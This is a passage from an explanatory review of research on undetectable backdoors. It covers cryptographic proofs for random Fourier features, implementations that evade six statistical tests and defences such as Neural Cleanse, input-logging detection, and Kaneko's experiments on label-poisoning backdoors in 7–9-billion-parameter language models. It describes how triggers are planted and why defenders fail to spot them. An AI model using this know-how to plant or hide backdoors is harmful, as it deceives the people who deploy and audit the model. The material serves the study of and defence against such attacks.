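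The second result holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, an older kind of model that compares inputs with a large set of random patterns and trains only a simple classifier on top. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, so the result depends on that belief being correct.

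This second proof doesn't cover encoders such as CLIP, because they learn their features through long training instead of drawing them at random. Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to practice.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second construction with ordinary scientific software. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The trigger is a fixed change that the attacker adds to an input. In the first version, it reversed 86.9% of the model's answers, while a random change reversed 48.9%, close to chance. With better settings, the trigger reversed at least 99.8% of answers and a random change still reversed about 50%. Six statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

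Those tests are weaker evidence than the proof, since a better test might succeed where six standard ones failed. But the proof guarantees hardness only as models grow, and Collins and colleagues didn't show that their small models, with at most 128 input values, are large enough for it to apply.

Eggen and colleagues extended the idea to two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Any classifier has to learn internal directions that separate its classes, and their attack exploits one of these instead of adding something foreign. Five defences, including Neural Cleanse, couldn't neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but don't prove it. They describe a preprint by Choudhary and colleagues that offers a proof for pretrained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues consider the comparison in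 that proof unrealistic, because its "clean" model is the original with random noise added to the weights.

### Undetectable models and undetectable inputs

A proof that a backdoored model is undetectable doesn't rule out detecting its triggered inputs. In the definition above, the test receives the model but no input from the attacker. Someone who screens incoming inputs will eventually receive one, and may learn something from it that they couldn't learn from the model alone.

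If a model has a signature backdoor, a defender with the weights can't forge a signature but can use the model's own signature check to recognise every triggered input. Eggen and colleagues tested defences that scan or modify the model, not ones that screen inputs, so their results don't show whether DeDe or BackdoorIDS would detect their trigger.

Collins and colleagues point out another possible weakness, which they didn't test. The guarantee covers a single snapshot of the model, but the attacker has to add the same change to an input each time they use the backdoor. If the defender logs the inputs, that change might show up as a pattern across many otherwise unrelated ones.

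A rough calculation suggests the pattern could be hard to see. If a share π of the logged inputs contains the change δ, the log's average shifts by πδ. The random error in an average of n inputs is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of an input value, so the shift stands out only when n is well above (σ / πδ)². If δ is as large as σ and one input in 10,000 is triggered, detecting the shift would take more than 100 million inputs. Looking for clusters instead might take fewer.

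*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a 2025 theoretical result by Christiano and colleagues. They study a game in which the attacker chooses a backdoored function and the defender must flag the trigger when it arrives. The defender can do this efficiently if the function comes from a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. The defender can't do so for the class of all programs of reasonable size, provided the attacker can obfuscate the program, meaning scramble it so that nobody can work out how it works. Some triggered inputs are therefore undetectable in principle, at least when the attacker can write any function they like into the model.

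Kaneko shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data has no such advantage. To plant a backdoor this way, the training process has to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples and B a check of whether the backdoor fires. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a trigger detector. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. Conversely, if a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't plant it through labels either.

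Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the number in a single position, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics were also about as easy to recover as to plant.

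The result doesn't cover an attacker who alters the weights directly, as a dishonest provider of encoders could. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the user of a downloaded model usually lacks.

Kaneko tried to fill this second gap by running an existing trigger-search tool on the backdoored model, then labelling its suggestions according to whether the backdoor fired. For triggers that required three to eight separate strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's chosen reply as its target, which a user who has never seen the backdoor fire wouldn't know.
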